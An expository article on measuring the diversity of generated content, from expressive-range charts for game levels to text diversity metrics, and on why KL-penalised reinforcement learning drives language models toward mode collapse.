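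Some cells stay empty because the axes depend on each other. Gravina and colleagues give the example of *Super Mario Bros.* scenes sorted by the moves they require. The player can't kill an enemy without jumping, so no search will fill a cell for scenes that require a kill but no jump.

Filling a cell shows that a level of that kind is possible, but not how often the original generator would make one. The MAP-Elites grid therefore measures only coverage, although Gravina and colleagues present it as an expressive range analysis that is a by-product of the search. MAP-Elites keeps one level per cell, so a finished grid always looks even. Smith and Whitehead could see Launchpad's bias towards straight levels only because they counted the levels in each cell. A developer can have a game draw its levels evenly from the finished grid, and players will then meet more variety. But this replaces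 the generator's output distribution with a new one and leaves the old one unmeasured.

### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Even when levels spread widely over a well-chosen chart, players may not notice the differences. Kate Compton, a maker of generative software, named this the "10,000 bowls of oatmeal" problem. A program can easily make 10,000 bowls of oatmeal with every oat in a different place, but nobody eating them would care. The space-exploration game *No Man's Sky* offered quintillions of planets, and Gravina and colleagues attribute much of the 2016 backlash against it to a lack of perceptible variety.

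Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, explain the problem using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand zeros have low complexity, because a two-line loop can print them, while the first thousand prime numbers take a longer program. Rabii and Cook consider a generator *G* that turns each input of a fixed length, or seed, into a different output. If |*G*| is the length of its code in bits, *N* is the number of outputs it can make and *K*\* is the complexity of the most complex one, then

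log₂ *N* ≤ *K*\* ≤ |*G*| + log₂ *N*.

The upper bound holds because anyone can recreate an output by running the generator on the right seed. The code and the seed therefore describe the output, and a seed needs only log₂ *N* bits to pick out one of *N* outputs. The lower bound follows from counting: *N* different outputs need *N* different descriptions, but only *N* − 1 bit strings are shorter than log₂ *N* bits, so at least one output needs a description of log₂ *N* bits or more.

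The marketing for the shooting game *Borderlands 3* promised over a billion guns. A seed of about 30 bits (log₂ of a billion), less than four typed characters, is enough to choose among a billion guns, and doubling the number takes one more bit. By the upper bound, any further complexity in a gun has to come from the code, which Rabii and Cook treat as a stand-in for the knowledge the designer put into the generator. A huge number of outputs is therefore poor evidence of a rich generator, since it requires only a short seed.

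The theorem doesn't measure the variety that players perceive, though. Thirty bits could distinguish a billion scratch patterns on one gun or a billion combinations of parts that all behave differently, and the bounds would be the same for code of the same length. High complexity doesn't make an output interesting either. Random noise has very high complexity, and so does a bowl of oatmeal if the description has to give the position of every oat. The theorem also counts the outputs a generator can make without accounting for how often it makes each one.

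### Comparing metrics with players

Researchers have to ask players what they perceive. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels* (Mariño, Reis and Lelis, 2015), 37 people played one level from each of four generators. After each level, they rated how strongly they agreed that it was enjoyable, good-looking and difficult, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7.

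Two of the generators were nearly identical on every metric. Both had an average linearity of 0.52 and scored 0.61 on a measure of how much a generator's levels differed in structure, and their average leniency was 0.45 and 0.48. But players enjoyed one more than the other, with average ratings of 2.24 and 2.70, a modest but statistically significant difference. Both generators joined short sections that people had already rated for difficulty. The preferred one arranged them so that difficulty rose and then fell, and the other arranged them at random. The order of the sections probably explains the difference in ratings, and none of the metrics that describe a single level take order into account.

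Average leniency ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 across the four generators, but players' difficulty ratings didn't differ significantly. Over all 148 levels, the correlation was only 0.199 between leniency and rated difficulty, and 0.18 between linearity and rated looks. No metric correlated with enjoyment. The leniency correlation may be misleadingly low, because Mariño and colleagues had tuned three of the generators by hand to match the difficulty of the fourth, which left less variation in difficulty to measure.

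Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Mario*, got much better results with simpler measurements. They used 2,715 ratings of 1,437 short levels, each about a tenth of the usual length, and tested 85 new metrics along with four older ones. Two of the volunteers had rated 453 levels in common, which gave a benchmark for how well one person's ratings predict another's:

| What people rated | Best single metric | Correlation with ratings | Correlation between two people |
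|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Looks | Presence or position of power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Leniency reached 0.53 for difficulty, well below a plain count of enemies. This result may not carry over to other games or even to other Mario generators. As Summerville and colleagues point out, all the levels came from one generator, whose difficulty setting works partly by adding enemies. The benchmark also uses ratings from only two people. Still, their low agreement about looks and enjoyment suggests that no metric could match every player's perception. One of them rated 38 levels twice, and even that person's two sets of ratings for looks correlated at only 0.55.

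A metric's name can also mislead. Summerville and colleagues expected people to prefer the look of symmetrical levels, but found that levels with worse symmetry scores got better ratings. Their formula adds up the differences between the four quarters of a level, so an empty level is perfectly symmetrical and a busy one usually is not. The metric therefore mostly measured how full a level was, and people disliked empty levels.

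Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, tried metrics from platform games on ten village-building programs from an annual competition. Each year, 8 to 11 judges had walked around each program's villages on three maps and scored the program from 0 to 10 for adaptation to the landscape, function, storytelling and looks. Hervé and Salge ran each program at the same 20 places on a map of their own (two programs crashed after 12 and 6 villages) and compared the average metrics with the judges' average scores. They found some relationship between the scores and metrics that count particular kinds of block, the number of different block types, and whether the surroundings supply the materials a village's blocks require. The number of block types also separated the programs clearly, while values for density, a metric adapted from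 platform games, overlapped heavily between programs.

This evidence is weak because averaging left only ten data points. With that few, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hervé and Salge compared more than a dozen metrics with four categories of score and an overall score, so they should expect about three correlations to pass that test by chance. The judges also never saw the villages that Hervé and Salge measured.

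None of these three studies asked people how varied a generator's output was. Mariño and colleagues explain that each participant would have had to play several levels from every generator, which would have made the experiment too long. Enjoyment ratings are an imperfect substitute, because players might easily notice whether a level is flat or hilly without preferring either. Linearity would then be a good axis for a chart despite not correlating with enjoyment. The difficulty results are more relevant, since leniency is supposed to track something players feel. Generators can have quite different leniency scores while players find their levels about equally hard.

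### What researchers do in practice

Withington and colleagues' survey of 86 level generators suggests that few researchers check their metrics against players' perceptions. The most common source of data was the level file itself, which 37 evaluations used. Human players took part in 27, more than Withington and colleagues expected, but only 8 evaluations used a questionnaire that earlier research had validated. More than twice as many used the researchers' own questions. The most popular kind of measurement, used in 33 evaluations, was a numerical score for the quality of each level. Withington and colleagues doubt that any single formula can capture a level's quality, and warn that such scores can be misleading.

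Comparisons with generators from earlier research were rarer still, appearing in only 11 evaluations. The three most common kinds of comparison were all with other versions of the same system. In 47 cases the researchers had invented their own game or level format, so nobody could apply an existing metric or compare an existing generator without adapting it first. Withington and colleagues suspect that some researchers include numbers mainly because reviewers expect them. They recommend more reuse of existing games and methods, and would rather let some papers describe a new generator without evaluating it than require an evaluation that reveals little.

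## Measuring how varied a set of texts is

Charts work for game levels because every level has the same format, with platforms and enemies that a program can count. Texts have no such standard parts, and the properties that matter in a short story mean little in a maths answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) chose three axes for stories, with nine genres, three styles and three tones, and had a language model sort each story. The model's labels matched people's 90% of the time, nearly as often as people's labels matched one another (92%). But these axes make 81 cells, far more than a few dozen stories could fill. Character and place names have no fixed list of categories, so Solati Dehkordi and Lampos checked how many of the other stories from the same prompt used the same names.

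Most measures of variety in text compare outputs with one another. Tevet and Berant give the general recipe in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*: take any score for how similar two sentences are, average it over every pair in the set, and reverse the sign. Researchers then need a rule for similarity, but no axes. They also avoid having to choose how finely to divide each axis, a drawback of grids that Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. However, a single score can show that a model's stories are alike without showing whether they are all sad or all set in Paris.

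### Counting kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers a question in five ways, one of them 80% of the time and the other four 5% each. The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct answers, which is 5. That seems too high for a model that gives the same answer most of the time.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If kind *i* has share *pᵢ*, then

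*C* = Σ *pᵢ*² = 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65.

The inverse of the collision probability, 1/*C*, is about 1.5. This is the effective number of kinds, meaning how many equally common kinds would give the same collision probability. For example, ten equally common kinds have a collision probability of 0.1 and an effective number of 10.

Shannon entropy gives another effective number. The entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, which is 0.78 here, and *e* raised to that power is about 2.2. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, explain that ecologists, who count species, treat all these measures as members of one family, the Hill numbers:

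*D_q* = (Σ *pᵢ^q*)^(1/(1−*q*)).

The order *q* sets how much weight common kinds get. Order 0 gives the number of kinds, and order 2 gives the inverse collision probability. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the entropy. As *q* grows without bound, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

The table compares the five-answer model with another that also gives its most common answer 80% of the time but splits the remaining 20% evenly among 200 others, at 0.1% each.

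| Measure | Four other answers at 5% | 200 other answers at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Count (order 0) | 5 | 201 |
| Order 0.5 | 3.2 | 52 |
| Exponential of entropy (order 1) | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Inverse collision probability (order 2) | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 1 / largest share (infinite order) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Collision probability is almost the same for both models, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. In the five-answer model, the uncommon answers make up 20% of the outputs and contribute 77% of the entropy, but only 0.01 of the 0.65 collision probability. An evaluator who reports only the inverse collision probability would rate the two models as about equally varied, although one has a long tail of unusual answers. A much rarer answer has little effect on nearly every measure. If the five-answer model also gave a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, the exponential of its entropy would rise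 by about 0.1%.

The count includes rare answers only once they appear in the sample. Fifty samples from the model with 201 kinds of answer would contain about 11 kinds on average, and 500 samples about 80. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that sample size confounded their count of unique valid outputs, since some models produced more valid outputs than others. They switched to comparing pairs of outputs.

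### Why collapse is cheap to detect

A set of *n* samples contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so comparisons grow much faster than samples. Fifty samples give 1,225 pairs. If the collision probability is 0.1, about 122 of those pairs should match. With ten equally likely answers, the count would usually fall between about 100 and 145. A model with a hundred equally likely answers would produce only about 12 matches, so fifty samples are plenty to tell the two models apart.

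Finding a rare output is much harder because pairing samples doesn't help. An output with a 1 in 10,000 probability has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in fifty samples.

Counting matches requires a definition of "the same". Exact matching works for one-word answers and stock jokes, but two long stories almost never match word for word, even if they share a plot. For programs, Shypula and colleagues use a stricter test of meaning: they run two programs on the same inputs and treat them as equivalent if every result agrees. For other text, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, replace the yes-or-no match with a similarity score *k* between 0 and 1. The collision probability becomes the expected similarity of two independent outputs *Y* and *Y′*:

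*C_k* = E[*k*(*Y*, *Y′*)].

The choice of *k* then determines what kind of variety the number describes.

### Wording

Distinct-*n*, a long-established measure, divides the number of distinct *n*-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of *n*-word sequences. It penalises long texts, because writers reuse words as a text gets longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists studying children's speech had the same problem, with scores falling as a child said more.

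Their replacement, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), changes the denominator. It divides the number of distinct sequences, *U*, by the number that *T* random draws would be expected to produce from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely items:

EAD = *U* / (*V* · [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*]).

The part in square brackets is the chance that a given item turns up at least once in *T* draws.

Researchers disagree about what *V* should be for sequences longer than one token. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use the size of the model's vocabulary for every length from one to five and average the results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power *n*. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 five-token sequences, of which 60,000 are distinct. The score for that length is 0.95 with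 the plain vocabulary size and 0.60 with its fifth power. EAD scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

EAD also can't distinguish a new answer from a rephrased old one. In Tevet and Berant's example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" share few words but give the same answer. If the five-answer model rephrased its most common answer each time, its EAD could be high even though 80% of its replies had the same content.

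### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *K* outputs with embeddings *e*₁ to *e_K*, the mean embedding distance is

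*D* = 1 − (2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))) · Σ_{*i*<*j*} cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*).

The expected cosine distance between two outputs is 1 minus their average similarity, so it is closely related to collision probability. If all answers of one kind had the same embedding and different kinds were at right angles, the five-answer model would have an expected distance of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the cosine between different kinds were 0.5, the distance would be half that, although the model would give each answer just as often. The score therefore depends on the embedding model as well as the texts. An embedding can also place "yes" and "no" answers to a question close together because they share a topic.

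Embedding models may be unreliable on unusual text. Shypula and colleagues point out that developers typically train and test them on human writing. To their knowledge, nobody had assessed whether these metrics capture real differences in content between language model outputs, which range from polished to incoherent.

Wording and meaning can change in opposite directions during training, as they did in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

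### Contradiction

Another approach is to check whether outputs contradict each other. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) scores a set of replies by subtracting the number of entailments from the number of contradictions, checking each pair in both directions. Neutral pairs do not affect the score.

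That total can grow with the number of replies, so Karouzos and colleagues use an average instead. For each pair, they subtract the classifier's probability of contradiction from its probability of entailment, and average over both directions to get *sᵢⱼ*. The diversity score is then

*D*_NLI = 1 − average(*sᵢⱼ*).

The score is 0 if all the outputs entail one another, 1 if they are all neutral towards one another and 2 if they all contradict one another. The five-answer model's expected score would be 0.35 if its kinds of answer were neutral towards each other and 0.70 if they contradicted each other.

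A natural language inference (NLI) classifier detects the difference between "yes" and "no", which embeddings can miss. But it labels five stories about unrelated events as neutral, so they score lower than answers that contradict each other about a single fact. NLI classifiers also work less well on long texts, because their training examples are single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues address this by comparing sentences in the same position, which could miss a contradiction between the opening of one answer and the end of another.

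### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score turns similarities into an effective number without first sorting outputs into kinds. Friedman and Dieng calculate it in three steps:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of the *n* outputs in an *n*-by-*n* matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues, *λ*₁ to *λₙ*. These are never negative (provided the similarity function meets a standard mathematical condition) and they add up to 1, so they can play the part of shares.
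3. Calculate the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*).

If outputs of the same kind have similarity 1 and outputs of different kinds have similarity 0, the non-zero eigenvalues equal each kind's share of the outputs. The five-answer model then scores 2.2, the same as before. If different kinds have similarity 0.5, the score falls to about 1.8, because the uncommon answers add less variety.

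Friedman and Dieng argue that an average similarity does not capture how features combine. They illustrate this with coloured shapes, where two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. A collection that is half red circles and half blue squares has an average similarity of 0.5. So does a collection split evenly between red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, although it has twice as many combinations. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first collection and about 2.8 for the second.

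Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi Score to other orders, as with Hill numbers. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Whatever the order, the score can't exceed the number of outputs, so a score from 16 samples isn't directly comparable with one from 1,000. Any fault in the similarities also affects the score. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from the same embedding similarities they use for another measure, and they warn that agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

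### Within a prompt and across prompts

The result of every formula here depends on which outputs go into the set. The model with one joke for each of a thousand topics has an effective number of 1,000 if the evaluator pools its replies across topics, but only 1 on any single topic.

Evaluators who want to measure variety within prompts usually score each prompt and then average the scores. The result depends on whether they invert the collision probabilities before or after averaging. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to half the prompts and chooses among ten equally common answers to the rest. The average effective number is 5.5, but the average collision probability is 0.55, and its inverse is only 1.8. Both summaries are correct, but 5.5 gives more weight to the varied prompts and 1.8 to the prompts that always get the same answer.

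### Variety and closeness to a reference

An effective number of 2 would be suspiciously low for story plots but normal for a coin toss, so it needs to be compared with a reference distribution. The lack of such a baseline is the central issue in one dispute about whether different models give the same answers. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get a ratio, *R*. A value above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a value below 1 indicates over-dispersion. If people chose equally among the five answers, their collision probability would be 0.2, and *R* would be 0.65/0.2 = 3.25, meaning that two of the model's answers would match more than three times as often as two people's.

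Matching the reference's variety isn't the same as matching the reference. If 80% of people answer "tea" and 80% of a model's replies are "coffee", with the other answers equally rare, *R* is exactly 1. The implication does hold in the other direction. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|*C_k*(*p*) − *C_k*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*),

where *p* is the target, *q* is the model and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much worse *q* predicts text from *p* than *p* itself does. A model that is close enough to the target in this sense must have nearly the right variety.

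Precision and recall separate two ways of missing a reference. In the original proposal by Sajjadi and colleagues in 2018, as Friedman and Dieng describe it, precision measures quality and recall measures how much of the reference distribution the model covers. A common later version uses embeddings. Around each reference text, the evaluator draws a ball that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts, and does the same for the model's outputs. Then

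precision = share of model outputs that lie inside some reference ball,

recall = share of reference texts that lie inside some model ball.

A model that gave only one of people's five answers would have a precision of 1, and a recall of 0.2 if people chose each answer equally often. But the model with shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent would score 1 on both, given enough samples, because it produces every answer. This version of recall measures coverage, so like a grid that records only which cells are full, it ignores how often each answer appears. It is also sensitive to outliers, since a text far from the others gets a very large ball.

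MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine text with human text, does take frequency into account. It embeds both collections, groups the embeddings into clusters and records the share of each collection in each cluster. Call the human shares *P* and the model's shares *Q*. For every *λ* between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture *R_λ* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q* and plots the point

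(exp(−*c* · KL(*Q*‖*R_λ*)), exp(−*c* · KL(*P*‖*R_λ*))),

where *c* is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the collections have no clusters in common. With the five answers as clusters and people choosing equally, the five-answer model scores about 0.36.

Swapping the human and model shares only swaps the axes of the curve, so the area stays the same. If people gave one answer 80% of the time and the model spread its answers evenly, MAUVE would still be about 0.36, although the model would be too varied. *R* would fall from 3.25 to 0.31. An evaluator can use MAUVE to detect that a model's distribution is wrong, but needs another measure to tell collapse from over-dispersion. MAUVE also depends on the number of clusters, because differences within a cluster don't count.

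Both methods rely on embeddings, so Shypula and colleagues' 2025 criticism also applies to them. A model's output can also be close to a reference because the model copied it. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the image generators whose pictures were hardest for people to tell from real ones tended to memorise training images and produce near-duplicates of them.

### Testing the measures against people

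Tevet and Berant ran the best-known early test of whether such measures track differences in content. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, and then to rephrase one of those responses five times. A good measure should give the set of different responses a higher score than the set of rephrasings. With 200 sets for each task, the correlations between score and type of set were:

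| Task | Distinct word sequences | Sentence embeddings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replying to an online comment | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuing a three-word prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The ranking changed when Tevet and Berant had a language model write the responses and varied its temperature. For replies to comments, a measure based on distinct word sequences had a correlation of 0.89 with temperature, compared with 0.80 for one based on embeddings and 0.81 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant took this as a hint that temperature mostly changes wording. A researcher who validates a measure by raising the temperature may therefore choose one that ignores content.

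Stasaski and Hearst tried their contradiction measure on the same replies. A version that weights each prediction by the classifier's confidence scored 0.62 on the content test, about the same as people and slightly higher than embeddings, but the differences were too small to rank the three. Its correlation with temperature was only 0.44.

Human ratings also give EAD some support. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, EAD had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those ratings, compared with 0.42 for the original distinct score. On film subtitles, the correlations were closer, at 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for the original score. Ten systems are too few to be confident about differences of that size.

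More recent work gives further reason to prefer measures of meaning. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences that had to use the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". They made some sets less varied by adding paraphrases, and corrupted others by shuffling the words or asking for nonsense. Measures of wording worked reasonably well on good sentences but gave nonsense high diversity scores. Measures using embeddings, including a version of the Vendi Score, were reliable on both.

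That test mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as its standard instead of human judgments. When Zhang and colleagues had five trained annotators check 70 pairs of sets, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator about which set was more diverse 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In early trials, they asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse set, but it chose the second one 87% of the time, so they had it score each set instead. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) also found that a language model and people mostly agreed about which of two models gave more varied responses, but the comparison covered only 18 prompts.

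Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report much worse results in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They compared automatic scores with people's ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories, and most correlations fell between −0.2 and 0.2, including those for EAD and embedding distance. But they applied these measures to the words and sentences within each story, and asked people about qualities such as creativity and surprise. A story can be creative without jumping between topics, so these weak correlations don't count against using the same measures to compare one story with another. More worryingly, the language model used as a judge gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks for creativity, while people gave them an average of 3.27 out of 5.

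## What mode collapse is and why training causes it

A model shows mode collapse when its outputs repeat or resemble one another more often than outputs from the target distribution, the one it is meant to match. Skobelev and colleagues' collision ratio *R* is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. *R* is above 1 when the model shows mode collapse, and a value below 1 means over-dispersion. Calculating *R* requires choosing a target first, and the right target depends on the request.

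### A coin, a sum and a baby name

When a model simulates a fair coin, two flips should match half the time. A model that outputs "heads" 90% of the time gives matching flips with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so *R* = 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. A model that always outputs "heads" has an *R* of 2, the highest possible value for a fair coin.

A model that always answers 12 when asked for 7 + 5 is just as repetitive, but its zero entropy isn't a sign of collapse, because only one answer is right. The target's collision probability is also 1, so *R* = 1. The model can have too much variety here, but not too little. For example, if it answers 12 in 90% of tries and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong numbers, *R* falls to 0.81.

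A request for a baby name has no obvious target. Suppose newborns share 1,000 equally common names, people asked to suggest a name choose evenly among 100, and a model chooses evenly among 10. Then *R* is 100 if the target is newborns' names and 10 if it is people's suggestions. A model that chose evenly among all 1,000 names would match the distribution of newborns' names exactly, but it would be over-dispersed compared with people's suggestions, with an *R* of 0.1.

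Some researchers define mode collapse without reference to a target distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes entropy falling during reinforcement learning (RL) until the model keeps giving the same few answers, even though many others would earn similar rewards. This definition excludes questions with one right answer, such as Einstein's date of birth, but it includes no threshold for how much variety is enough. When the researchers asked an open model, Qwen3-8B, to name a shade of blue 100 times, it named 18 different shades. A version they had trained for variety named 40. Judging whether 18 is too few or 40 too many would require knowing how many different shades 100 people would name.

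### Model collapse is something else

Model collapse happens when models train on the output of earlier models. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how the distribution narrows as each generation loses more of the tails, the rare cases at the edges of the original data.

Researchers often study this with a toy model. They fit a bell curve to *n* numbers, draw *n* new numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and so on. If each round uses only the newest numbers, sampling errors build up and the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If each round also keeps all the earlier numbers, including the originals, the expected variance settles slightly below its original value, at about 98% of it when *n* is 100. Qiao and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero if each round keeps all the earlier numbers but adds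 only the new ones closest to some preferred value.

Mode collapse doesn't require a chain of models. It can occur in one model that has trained only on human writing and human preferences.

### The optimum of RL with a penalty

In RL, developers usually combine a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model they started from. As Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, set it out, training maximises

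average reward − *β* · KL(*π*‖*π*_ref),

where *π* is the model in training, *π*_ref is the reference model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(*π*/*π*_ref) over the trained model's own outputs. The distribution that maximises this expression has a simple form. The probability of an answer *y* with reward *r*(*y*) is

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

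where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. With *β* = 0.05, the higher-reward answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the split goes from 50:50 to about 88:12. The table shows the result for other values of *β*, with the original 50:50 split as the target for *R*.

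| *β* | Better answer : worse answer | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 : 48 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 73 : 27 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 88 : 12 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 : 0.005 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | about 3 × 10⁴³ : 1 | 2.00 |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, and would occur even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of *β*, but Shah and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 1, which would have a much milder effect in this example. The effect of *β* also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *β*.

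If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as before training, whatever the value of *β*. This matters for maths and coding, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer 10% of the time, a second correct answer 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. With a weak penalty, the wrong answers almost disappear and the correct ones end near 91% and 9%.

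Whether that counts as mode collapse depends on the target. *R* is 1 if the target is the reference model's own mix of correct answers, and 1.67 if it is an even split between them. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so they count a lopsided result as a failure. A developer might be satisfied with it if they want the model to keep people's habit of giving some good answers more often than others.

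When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, *β* determines which is more likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1 but is only about a seventh as likely at the start. The two are equally likely at the optimum when *β* is about 0.132. A larger *β* favours the answer that started out more likely and a smaller one favours the answer with the higher reward, so only a narrow range of values gives both similar probabilities.

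Researchers often expect a different penalty, KL(*π*_ref‖*π*), to preserve more variety, because it becomes large when a model drops anything the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the optimal model can be varied or concentrated under either penalty. They also found that, under both, two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model.

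The formula also implies that if rewards are finite and *β* is above zero, every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means that answers become impossible. In the last row of the table, the worse answer is still possible, but it is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it, and *R* is at its maximum.

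### Where practice departs from the formula

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The formula explains this only in part, so something in the training process must also have contributed. The formula preserves the starting ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 2, so it predicts a single answer only if that ratio was already extreme. It also rules out a switch to the less likely number, so any run that settled on 2 did not reach the optimum.

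One possible reason is that common software doesn't optimise the stated objective exactly. No one can calculate the KL penalty over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues showed that the way GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, uses this estimate pushes the model in a somewhat wrong direction. Another way of applying the penalty that they analysed has no effect on average.

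GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards. Among answers that score above a chosen threshold, the rarer ones get a bonus that cancels their lower starting probability. If one correct answer starts out 10 times as likely as another and *β* = 0.05, the rarer one gets an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 10 ≈ 0.115, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

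Collapse was much less clear in another small model, trained on open-ended chat requests. Ordinary RL lowered a diversity score based on sentence embeddings from 0.220 to about 0.19, but raised expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which measures variety in wording, from 0.41 to about 0.50. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with another. The modified rewards raised this average to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the penalty, but did not restore the embedding score.

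### Is maximising reward itself the cause?

In 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued that plain reward maximisation is the wrong objective for a language model because it makes the distribution collapse. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that maximising the average reward causes collapse even among equally good answers, and that more exploration or a stronger penalty only delays it.

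They study a simplified model that has one adjustable score for each complete answer and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Gradient ascent, the standard way of training, repeatedly nudges the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i* and *aᵢ* is its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/d*t* ln(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*.

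Two equally good answers have the same *a*, but the more common one gets a larger push because training multiplies *a* by the answer's probability. The common answer then becomes more common, so its next push is even larger.

The effect can be large. If the model starts with two correct answers at 10% and 1%, then under the equation, the ratio between them grows from 10:1 to about 77:1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 10% of outputs, and to about 250:1 by the time they have fallen to 1%. These figures assume exact updates and no penalty. The ratio changes more slowly as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer. If every possible answer earned the same reward from the start, the probabilities would not change.

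This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs went further than their formula predicts. But Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that collapse is inevitable whatever the algorithm. The average reward is the same whether a model splits two correct answers evenly or always gives one of them, so the drift comes from how gradient ascent changes softmax scores, not from the objective. An algorithm that changed each score in proportion to *aᵢ* alone would leave the ratio between equally good answers unchanged. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, which then has a single best distribution that keeps the 10:1 ratio. And a real language model has no separate score for each answer, since all its answers depend on the same parameters.

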